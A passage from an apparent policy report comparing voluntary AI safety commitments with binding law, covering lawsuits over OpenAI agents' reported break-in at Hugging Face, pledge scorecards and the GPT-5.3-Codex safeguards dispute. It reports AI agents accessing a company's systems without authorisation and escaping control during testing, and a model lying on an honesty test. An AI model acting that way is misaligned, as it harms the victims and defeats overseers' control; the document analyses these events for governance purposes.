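- This happened outside a test designed to bring out that behaviour. OpenAI was testing hacking ability, and had not planned an attack on a real company, so this condition arguably holds.
- The episode demonstrates a materially increased risk of catastrophe. Arnold and Llerena think this is the hardest to satisfy, because an intrusion with limited losses is a long way from mass casualties.

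Under these laws, a developer must determine whether its model deceived it before it has to file a report. This is backwards, because an official usually needs the report to find that out. New York uses the same definition, so its shorter deadline would have made no difference to an incident outside that definition.

One duty in SB 53 better fits the tests at OpenAI, which were internal use. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page quotes the law's requirement that a large developer send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models, normally every three months. But the developer writes the assessment, and California exempts these summaries from its public records law.

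All these deadlines also start only when a company discovers an incident. OpenAI has said that it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it. A developer that monitors its agents poorly will discover incidents late or never, so its deadlines will start late or not at all. None of the AI-specific rules above required OpenAI to notify the victim directly.

### The lawsuits over Hugging Face

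Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a New York non-profit, sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 29 September. It seeks a court order barring OpenAI and its agents from accessing computers without authorisation, but no damages. *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026) cites a CNBC report that this appears to be the first public case seeking to hold a developer liable for harm by its own rogue systems.

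LASST brought its claim under California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets private plaintiffs sue over a business practice that breaks another law, in this case the state's anti-hacking statute. Hugging Face is not a party, so LASST had to show a loss of its own. It says it diverted staff and money to deal with the hack. California's supreme court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association in 2023.

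It is harder to establish what anyone at OpenAI knew. Lotz (2026), in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*, quotes the claim that staff caused the access "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness". LASST has to persuade a court that running dangerous tests without the usual cyber safeguards amounts to one of these. AB 316, a 2025 California law, prevents OpenAI from using the defence that the agents acted on their own. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

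California Attorney General Rob Bonta then announced a formal investigation in August and served a subpoena in late September, according to his office's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). He sued OpenAI on 16 November. The first page of his office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law, but not SB 53. Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled the public by describing robust monitoring and secure test environments while failing to follow its own policies. He also alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than eighty times during testing, and that it answered his subpoenas with little beyond public material and redacted messages.

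OpenAI disputes being portrayed as secretive. In a statement quoted in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026), it pointed to its technical report, the independent report it had commissioned and the organisations it had notified. It also objected that the suit singles it out for a problem every major laboratory has found.

Bonta is asking for $2,500 per violation from each defendant, so the total depends on how a court counts violations. A defendant would owe $200,000 if the court counted each of eighty losses of control as one violation, but $2.5 billion if a misleading statement reached a million Californians and the court counted each of them. No judgment is known in either lawsuit.

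California could thus bring a case under general law that its specialised AI law did not clearly support. Bonta's theory also depends on promises that no law required OpenAI to make in those words. A developer that had never called its sandboxes secure would be harder to accuse of deception, though it could still face the nuisance claim.

### Voluntary frameworks and law compared

| | Voluntary frameworks | Binding law | Where the law is also vague |
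|---|---|---|---|
| Testing | Companies promise tests and mostly choose the method and pass mark | EU requires evaluation; California and New York require developers to describe theirs | "State of the art" in the EU; no minimum test in the two states |
| Outside audit | Joint Commitment promises an auditor or evaluator, with no standard or public report | Commission can evaluate a model itself or appoint experts; the state laws covered here require disclosure of any outside evaluators' role | How qualified or independent an evaluator must be, and how much it must see |
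| Incident reporting | General promises to share information | Fixed recipients, and deadlines in days or hours in the states | What counts as "serious" in the EU, and as deception or increased catastrophic risk in the states |
| Accountability | Companies assign roles and may create board committees | A named authority can demand answers, and some whistleblowers have protection | How much of a framework a company may soften before a regulator objects |
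| Penalties | Bad publicity, or removal from a list | Fines, court orders and, in the EU, withdrawal of a model | How courts count violations, and how the Commission will scale a first fine |

The law is clearest about who must answer to whom and what happens if they refuse. The legal texts are nearly as open-ended about testing as the pledges are, because legislators had no better measuring methods than the companies did. A judge deciding whether an evaluation was state of the art will probably look at the Code, the work of the international measurement network and what other developers do, so voluntary work supplies much of the content of the binding rule.

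### The case for staying voluntary

The best argument for voluntary frameworks is speed. KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026) reports that on 4 September, Scott Wiener of California, Alex Bores of New York and Daniel Didech of Illinois called on AI companies to agree on an industry-wide safety pact. Wiener wrote SB 53 and Bores sponsored the RAISE Act, so neither was opposed to legislation. Six companies signed the Joint Commitment at the White House 25 days later, when a legislature would have struggled to hold even a first hearing in that time.

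Companies can also act on dangers that legislators have not defined. About a month after the Hugging Face disclosure, OpenAI announced that its upcoming model, Astra, had reached a critical cybersecurity threshold. Fortune (2026) reports that it paused some internal work on the model until it had stronger security. The threshold is not in any statute, but SB 53 already required OpenAI to follow its own framework, which weakens the pause as evidence for relying on voluntary commitments alone.

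Law may also discourage candour. OpenAI published an account of the break-in and commissioned an outside report, and within four months two plaintiffs had sued it. A rival's lawyers might conclude that it is safer to investigate less closely and publish less. Arnold and Llerena also warn that companies which volunteer information attract more scrutiny than those which do not, but they treat this as an argument for binding law, because no developer would gain by staying silent if all had to report the same things.

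Cost is also a fair objection, since a start-up cannot afford a compliance department the way a large company can. The revenue test in California and New York mostly addresses this objection in those states. The EU's threshold depends only on computing power, though a firm that can afford 10^25 operations is rarely small.

### The case for law

The main argument for law is that binding every developer removes much of the competitive pressure that led Anthropic to drop its general promise to pause, at least within the law's territory. Law also applies to companies that decline to sign voluntary codes, as Meta did with the EU Code.

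Authorities can also obtain evidence that a company does not want to share. If Bonta's account of his subpoenas is right, this power has limits, but he can go to court, which a reader dissatisfied with an OECD report cannot do.

Some companies have come round to this view. OpenAI opposed SB 53 before asking California in August 2026 to toughen it. In December, Microsoft went further. Microsoft's *AI Safety Can’t Wait* (2026) calls for compulsory government testing of the most advanced models before release, alongside the developer's own tests and independent assessment. The company's other proposals include:

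- Graduated legal limits on AI that conducts AI research by itself, with stronger safeguards as autonomy and risk increase.
- Powers, set out in advance, to demand information, impose conditions on a release, and if necessary restrict a developer's access to computing power.
- Identity checks on customers who want very large amounts of computing power or access to dangerous capabilities.
- A tested "safety brake" outside the model, for systems where errors have grave consequences.
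- Separate channels for compulsory reports of critical incidents, joint work to contain them, and protected sharing of near misses.

Microsoft has a commercial interest in how governments write these rules. It sells computing power and security products, and it can afford compliance more easily than most rivals. It also wants governments to build on practices that industry has already developed, which could let the largest companies set much of the standard they are judged by. This is a reason to give smaller developers and independent researchers a part in setting the standards, though it doesn't refute the proposal.

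The proposal also does not specify what a model must do to fail, which is the hardest choice. Making the White House's secret review compulsory would bring in developers that decline to join, but it would not make clear what counts as a pass. It would also require far more evaluators than the European Commission's unit of 36.

Timing is the other difficulty. A test at release would have come too late to prevent OpenAI's agents from breaking into Hugging Face, because one of the two models had not yet been released. Microsoft's proposed limits on autonomous research and its safety brake could apply earlier, depending on how legislators define the covered systems. Arnold and Llerena instead want developers to report regularly on unreleased models, with lighter duties for near misses and fuller ones for serious incidents. They would let an agency adjust these categories as it learns which warnings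 matter. They would also give the agency the power to investigate, because existing state laws require developers to report little more than a date and a short summary.

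## Whether companies keep their voluntary commitments

The case for binding law depends partly on how well companies keep their voluntary commitments. Researchers have tried to assess this, but many of the commitments are too vague for anyone to tell whether they were kept. In the White House pledges of 2023, for example, companies committed to "protecting children" without saying which harms they meant or how much effort would be enough.

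Even when a promise is precise, companies don't publish most of the evidence about whether they kept it. Graders who see only published documents can't tell a company that does nothing from one that keeps its promise without saying so. Suppose 12 of 16 companies restrict access to their models' weights, but only four say so in public. A careful grader would report a score of 25% when the true figure is 75%. Graders can also score a company too high if it still advertises a safeguard that it switched off last month.

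Few promises are as easy to check as a promise to publish a specific document by a set date. Anyone can see, for example, that only twelve of the twenty Seoul signatories have published the safety framework they promised.

### Scoring the White House pledges

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored the fifteen companies that signed the commitments in 2023 and Apple, which joined in July 2024. It divided the eight pledges into 30 indicators based on their wording. A company got one point for an indicator if, by 31 December 2024, it had published enough evidence that it did what the text describes, and zero otherwise. Leaks, news reports and outside analyses did not count.

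Two researchers independently scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 363 (about 76%), and the whole team settled the other 117 by discussion. That is a fair amount of disagreement for yes-or-no questions, and Wang and colleagues attribute much of it to the wording of the pledges.

The mean score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, or 25 of the 30 points, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%. Apple came last with 13%, or four points. The scores also varied widely between pledges:

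| Pledge | Mean score | What lies behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Watermarks and provenance | 92% | Half the companies made no sound or image models and got full marks by default |
| Public reporting | 64% | All sixteen described their models' capabilities, but few published safety results |
| Research on risks to society | 55% | Only Google and Inflection showed that their trust and safety teams had real authority |
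| Information sharing | 53% | All sixteen had joined a US government consortium, but only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared unpublished information with the government |
| Red-teaming | 35% | Only OpenAI and Anthropic covered every risk the pledge lists |
| Help with society's greatest challenges | 35% | No company showed a sustained effort to explain AI to citizens |
| Rewards for outsiders who report weaknesses | 34% | Eight companies scored zero |
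| Security of model weights | 17% or 23% | At least ten companies scored zero |

The high average for watermarks is therefore partly an artefact. Among the eight companies that made sound or image models, the average was about 84%, still higher than for any other pledge.

Wang and colleagues give Palantir zero for weight security in their text but full marks in their chart, so there are two possible averages for that pledge. Weight security is the worst-kept pledge whichever score is used, and the overall mean rounds to 53% in both cases.

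### How a single point arises

Under the pledge on weight security, companies promised to limit access to model weights "to those whose job function requires it". To earn the point, a company had to state that it restricts access to the weights themselves, and rules about access to data or code did not count.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy described tools for managing access, but the researchers gave the company zero because they found no clear statement that the tools restricted access to model weights. OpenAI and Microsoft earned the point for describing secure research environments and a procedure for controlling access.

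Anthropic is very unlikely to let every employee copy the weights of its best model, so it probably scored zero because it did not state publicly that it restricts access. One sentence saying so would have tied it with OpenAI for first place. Companies also did not pledge to publish their security arrangements, and publishing too much detail would help someone trying to steal the weights.

Some indicators fit certain companies badly. Wang and colleagues assessed Meta on Llama 3.3, a model whose weights anyone can download. Meta's zero for weight security is therefore little evidence of how it guards its unreleased models, which are the ones the pledge covers. On child protection, Meta earned the point by working with two child-safety organisations, even though end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents detection of child sexual exploitation. The researchers gave credit for constructive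 steps regardless of a company's other conduct, because the pledge provided no way to weigh one against the other.

### Early and late signatories

The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, and the eight that signed in September averaged 45%. Wang and colleagues suggest that the first group's business practices were already closer to the pledges.

The scores differ even more by membership of the Frontier Model Forum. Its six members averaged 74%, and the other ten companies averaged 41%. Inflection, the only early signatory outside the Forum, scored 37%, below the average of the later group. Inflection is an imperfect test because Microsoft had hired away most of its staff in 2024. Still, signing early seems to have mattered less than being a large developer with a frontier model and many staff to write about it.

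An earlier, smaller check gave similar results. In 2024 Melissa Heikkilä of MIT Technology Review asked the first seven signatories what they had done, and six replied. She found progress on red-teaming and watermarks but less on information sharing and outside reporting. Both sets of results describe companies as they were in 2024, before the first binding rules for advanced models took effect.

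### The AI Safety Index of summer 2026

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) covers newer evidence and a wider range of conduct. The institute collected material on nine companies until 3 June and organised it under 37 indicators in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing. Existential safety means plans for keeping control of AI that matches or exceeds human abilities.

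Seven outside reviewers assigned the grades, including Stuart Russell of Berkeley, Robert Trager of Oxford and Yi Zeng of Renmin University. Each reviewer graded the domains closest to their expertise and decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged the reviewers' grades for each domain, then averaged the six domain grades. It kept individual reviewers' grades confidential.

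| Company | December 2025 | July 2026 | Score (maximum 4.3) | Risk assessment | Current harms | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | 2.66 | C+ | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | 2.28 | C+ | C | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | 2.01 | C+ | C | D |
| Meta | D | D+ | 1.32 | D+ | D- | F |
| Z.ai | D | D- | 0.88 | F | C- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | 0.87 | F | C- | F |
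| xAI | D | F | 0.65 | D- | F | F |
| DeepSeek | D | F | 0.47 | F | D- | F |
| Mistral | Not graded | F | 0.33 | F | F | F |

OpenAI's grade fell, but its score was only 0.02 points below the 2.3 needed for a C+, and the institute still calls it a C+ in one passage. Meta's rise from sixth place to fourth and xAI's fall from fourth to seventh are larger changes. However, the institute had added indicators on safety incidents and military use since December, and xAI had stopped answering its survey, so the new grades reflect changes in the evidence as well as in the companies' conduct.

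The reviewers' most serious finding on broken promises is that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause if their models approached a danger threshold. Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite is the best-known case. One reviewer objected that OpenAI's framework lets it adjust requirements based on what competitors do, and that Google DeepMind had in effect voided its earlier pause commitments. This finding is stronger evidence than the letter grades because anyone can compare old and new versions of the published frameworks.

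The institute campaigns for strict limits on advanced AI, and its chair, Max Tegmark, said in announcing the results that AI companies "are sprinting toward a cliff". Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that several reviewers share these concerns. Two of the ten information-sharing indicators also reward companies for cooperating with the institute, one for answering its survey and one for endorsing a statement against superintelligence it organised. This doesn't make the evidence false, but a panel with other priorities might have graded it quite differently.

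Five of the nine companies answered the survey: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai. Mistral did not, and after receiving the lowest score it told Axios that the Index penalises open models. It argued that its customers can add the safety controls they need and that outsiders can examine the models. That is a reasonable objection to some indicators, but it doesn't explain why Mistral hasn't published the safety framework it promised in Seoul. Meta and Nvidia have also released open-weight models, and both have published safety frameworks.

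The Future of Life Institute, like the researchers who scored the White House pledges, had to assume that companies' official reports were truthful. It left the security of model weights out of its assessment because companies disclose so little about it.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

The Midas Project alleges that OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex without the safeguards its promise required. Readers can check this allegation against the text of the promise, and a single disputed case like this can reveal more than an average across many promises.

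OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has a table listing capability levels, the risks they create, and the safeguards for each. In the safeguards column, OpenAI promises to "require safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment" before large-scale internal deployment of a model with "High" cybersecurity capability. In the risk column, it writes that such a model could get around OpenAI's controls "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction.

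According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the company could not rule out that the model had reached "High", so it treated the model as if it had and applied its safeguards against misuse by customers. Software monitored how staff used the model, but only after the fact. OpenAI conceded that this monitoring would not be adequate for a formal report on the safeguards for internal deployment.

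OpenAI argued that it did not need such safeguards yet. It said it had meant the ambiguous wording to cover only models that combined high cyber capability with long-range autonomy, and it had no evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex had that autonomy. In *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026), a spokesperson said that substitute tests and the company's own experts supported this view.

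Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode replied that the text "doesn't look ambiguous to me". Calvin is a critic of OpenAI, and Encode's founder sits on the AI Safety Index panel. Zach Stein-Perlman, who tracks AI companies' safety practices, is a better witness because he summarised the framework in April 2025, ten months before the dispute. He wrote in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that high cyber capability would "probably" trigger the misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal deployment. The Midas Project later read the rule the same way, though Stein-Perlman had some doubt.

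The Midas Project's reading fits the text better. The column on safeguards sets no condition about autonomy, and the phrase OpenAI relies on appears in the column that explains the risk. OpenAI can answer that the two columns should be read together and that the heading above the safeguards calls them "guidelines".

Even on OpenAI's reading, there was little evidence that the model lacked long-range autonomy, because the company had no robust test for it. The system card reports that the US government's testers saw the model produce new findings after tens of hours of analysis. People had set the task, so this doesn't prove autonomy in OpenAI's sense, but it makes a lack of autonomy harder to assume. OpenAI treated the model as highly capable at hacking because it couldn't rule that out, but it didn't apply the same standard of proof to autonomy, which it treated as absent because nobody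 had shown otherwise.

OpenAI said it had only "recently realized" that the wording of its promise was unclear. By then its model had met the condition. Promises hardly constrain a company that can decide what they mean after they come due.

California's attorney general declined to tell Nolan whether he was investigating, and OpenAI said it was confident it had complied with the law. In July, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, experts again questioned whether the company had properly implemented the same safeguards, according to Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026).

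A similar dispute might now be harder to bring under California's AI safety law. OpenAI designates a separate document, its *Frontier Governance Framework*, as its official framework under the law. The *Preparedness Framework* remains in place and covers practices that go beyond legal requirements. Anthropic also published a separate, much thinner document for the law, according to Gallagher's account of these cases for the Midas Project, *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. The state can still act against misleading statements about compliance, but a company faces less risk when it breaks detailed promises made in a document other than its official framework.

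Gallagher describes a more clear-cut case at xAI. In August 2025 the company set a rule against deploying any model that lied more than half the time on an honesty test called MASK. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which had lied 71.9% of the time. xAI replied that the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding. Readers can judge that defense because the limit was a number. Google told the Midas Project that it had run extra safety evaluations on an updated model, but readers cannot judge them in the same way because Google did not publish them before release.

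### Why companies keep some promises and not others

Companies may simply keep the promises that also help their business. The pledge on public reporting is a fairly good test of this idea. All sixteen companies in the study by Wang and colleagues described what their models could do, which is also advertising. Fifteen listed inappropriate uses, which may help them if a customer misuses the product. Only five published safety evaluations for severe risks, and only five published results of adversarial testing.

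The same companies made all of these promises in the same pledge, so differences in size or publicity cannot explain the gap. The comparison is still not conclusive, because safety evaluations cost more than producing a list of features, and a company like Adobe has less reason to test an image generator for weapons risks. Rewards for reporting flaws are also cheap, and they are useful to a developer, yet half the companies showed no sign of offering them.

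Companies prefer to cite competition when explaining why they weakened their pledges to pause. Gallagher reports that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, said the company could not make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead". Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, said the policy had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", though he did not think the company had made unreasonable decisions as a result. Both men were explaining their own company's retreat, and had an incentive to cite competition rather than profit because it sounds better.

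Predictions are less open to that suspicion. In July 2024 Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht wrote that companies would easily discard such policies once they became "inconvenient". They were right, but that doesn't show that competition was the cause, because a pause costs a company revenue even if it has no rivals.

Public attention may also matter, since the most closely watched AI developers scored highest on the White House pledges. But Wang and colleagues counted only published evidence, and companies that face more questions tend to publish more, so higher scores may partly reflect disclosure. Apple came last despite attracting more press than nearly any other company, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off.

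Of the three explanations, business interest fits the data best, mainly in explaining what companies choose to publish. Competition could explain why companies weakened their pledges to pause, but its effect is hard to separate from what they would lose by pausing even without competitors. These data can't isolate the effect of attention because the most closely watched developers are also among the largest and richest.

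### Did the pledges change anything?

Neither set of scores measures whether signing changed what the companies did. Much of the promised testing was probably under way already. Researchers would need to know what the companies did before they signed, or compare them with similar companies that never signed. If a company earned 20 of 30 points but would have earned 19 without signing, its score would be 67%, even though the pledge accounted for only one point.

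The scores also cannot show that keeping promises makes models safer. OpenAI had the best record on the White House pledges in 2024, but its agents broke into Hugging Face in 2026. This doesn't prove that the pledges were useless, since the company might have had more accidents without them. In the Index, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud failed on risk assessment but did better than Meta on current harms. With only nine companies and many differences between them, such comparisons are very weak evidence.

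### Evidence from the chemical industry

Researchers have been able to compare chemical companies that belonged to an industry safety programme with companies that did not. In 1984 gas from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The American chemical industry's trade association later required its members to join Responsible Care, a programme of safety and environmental codes. In the programme's early years, the association neither required outside audits nor publicly penalised members that ignored the codes. Many chemical companies did not belong to the association, and federal law required both members and non-members to report their toxic releases to a public register.

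Andrew King and Michael Lenox used that register in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000) and found that members improved their environmental performance more slowly than non-members. In *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (2013), Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger found that members' plants released about 16% more pollution, weighted by toxicity, than comparable plants outside the programme.

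*Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents* (2013), by the same two economists, estimated that the programme had cut the likelihood of accidents at members' plants by roughly two-thirds. The programme may have worked better on accidents than on pollution because an explosion injures a company's own workers and shuts its plant, whereas much of the harm from pollution falls on the neighbours. If so, voluntary promises work best where a company already has a reason to keep them, which is also the pattern in what AI developers publish.

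The comparison is imperfect. Companies chose whether to join the association, and statistical adjustments may not remove every difference between members and non-members. There are also thousands of chemical plants but only a handful of frontier AI developers. The larger obstacle is that AI has nothing like the toxic release register. Researchers cannot repeat the chemical studies for AI until signatories and non-signatories are required to report the same incidents in the same way.
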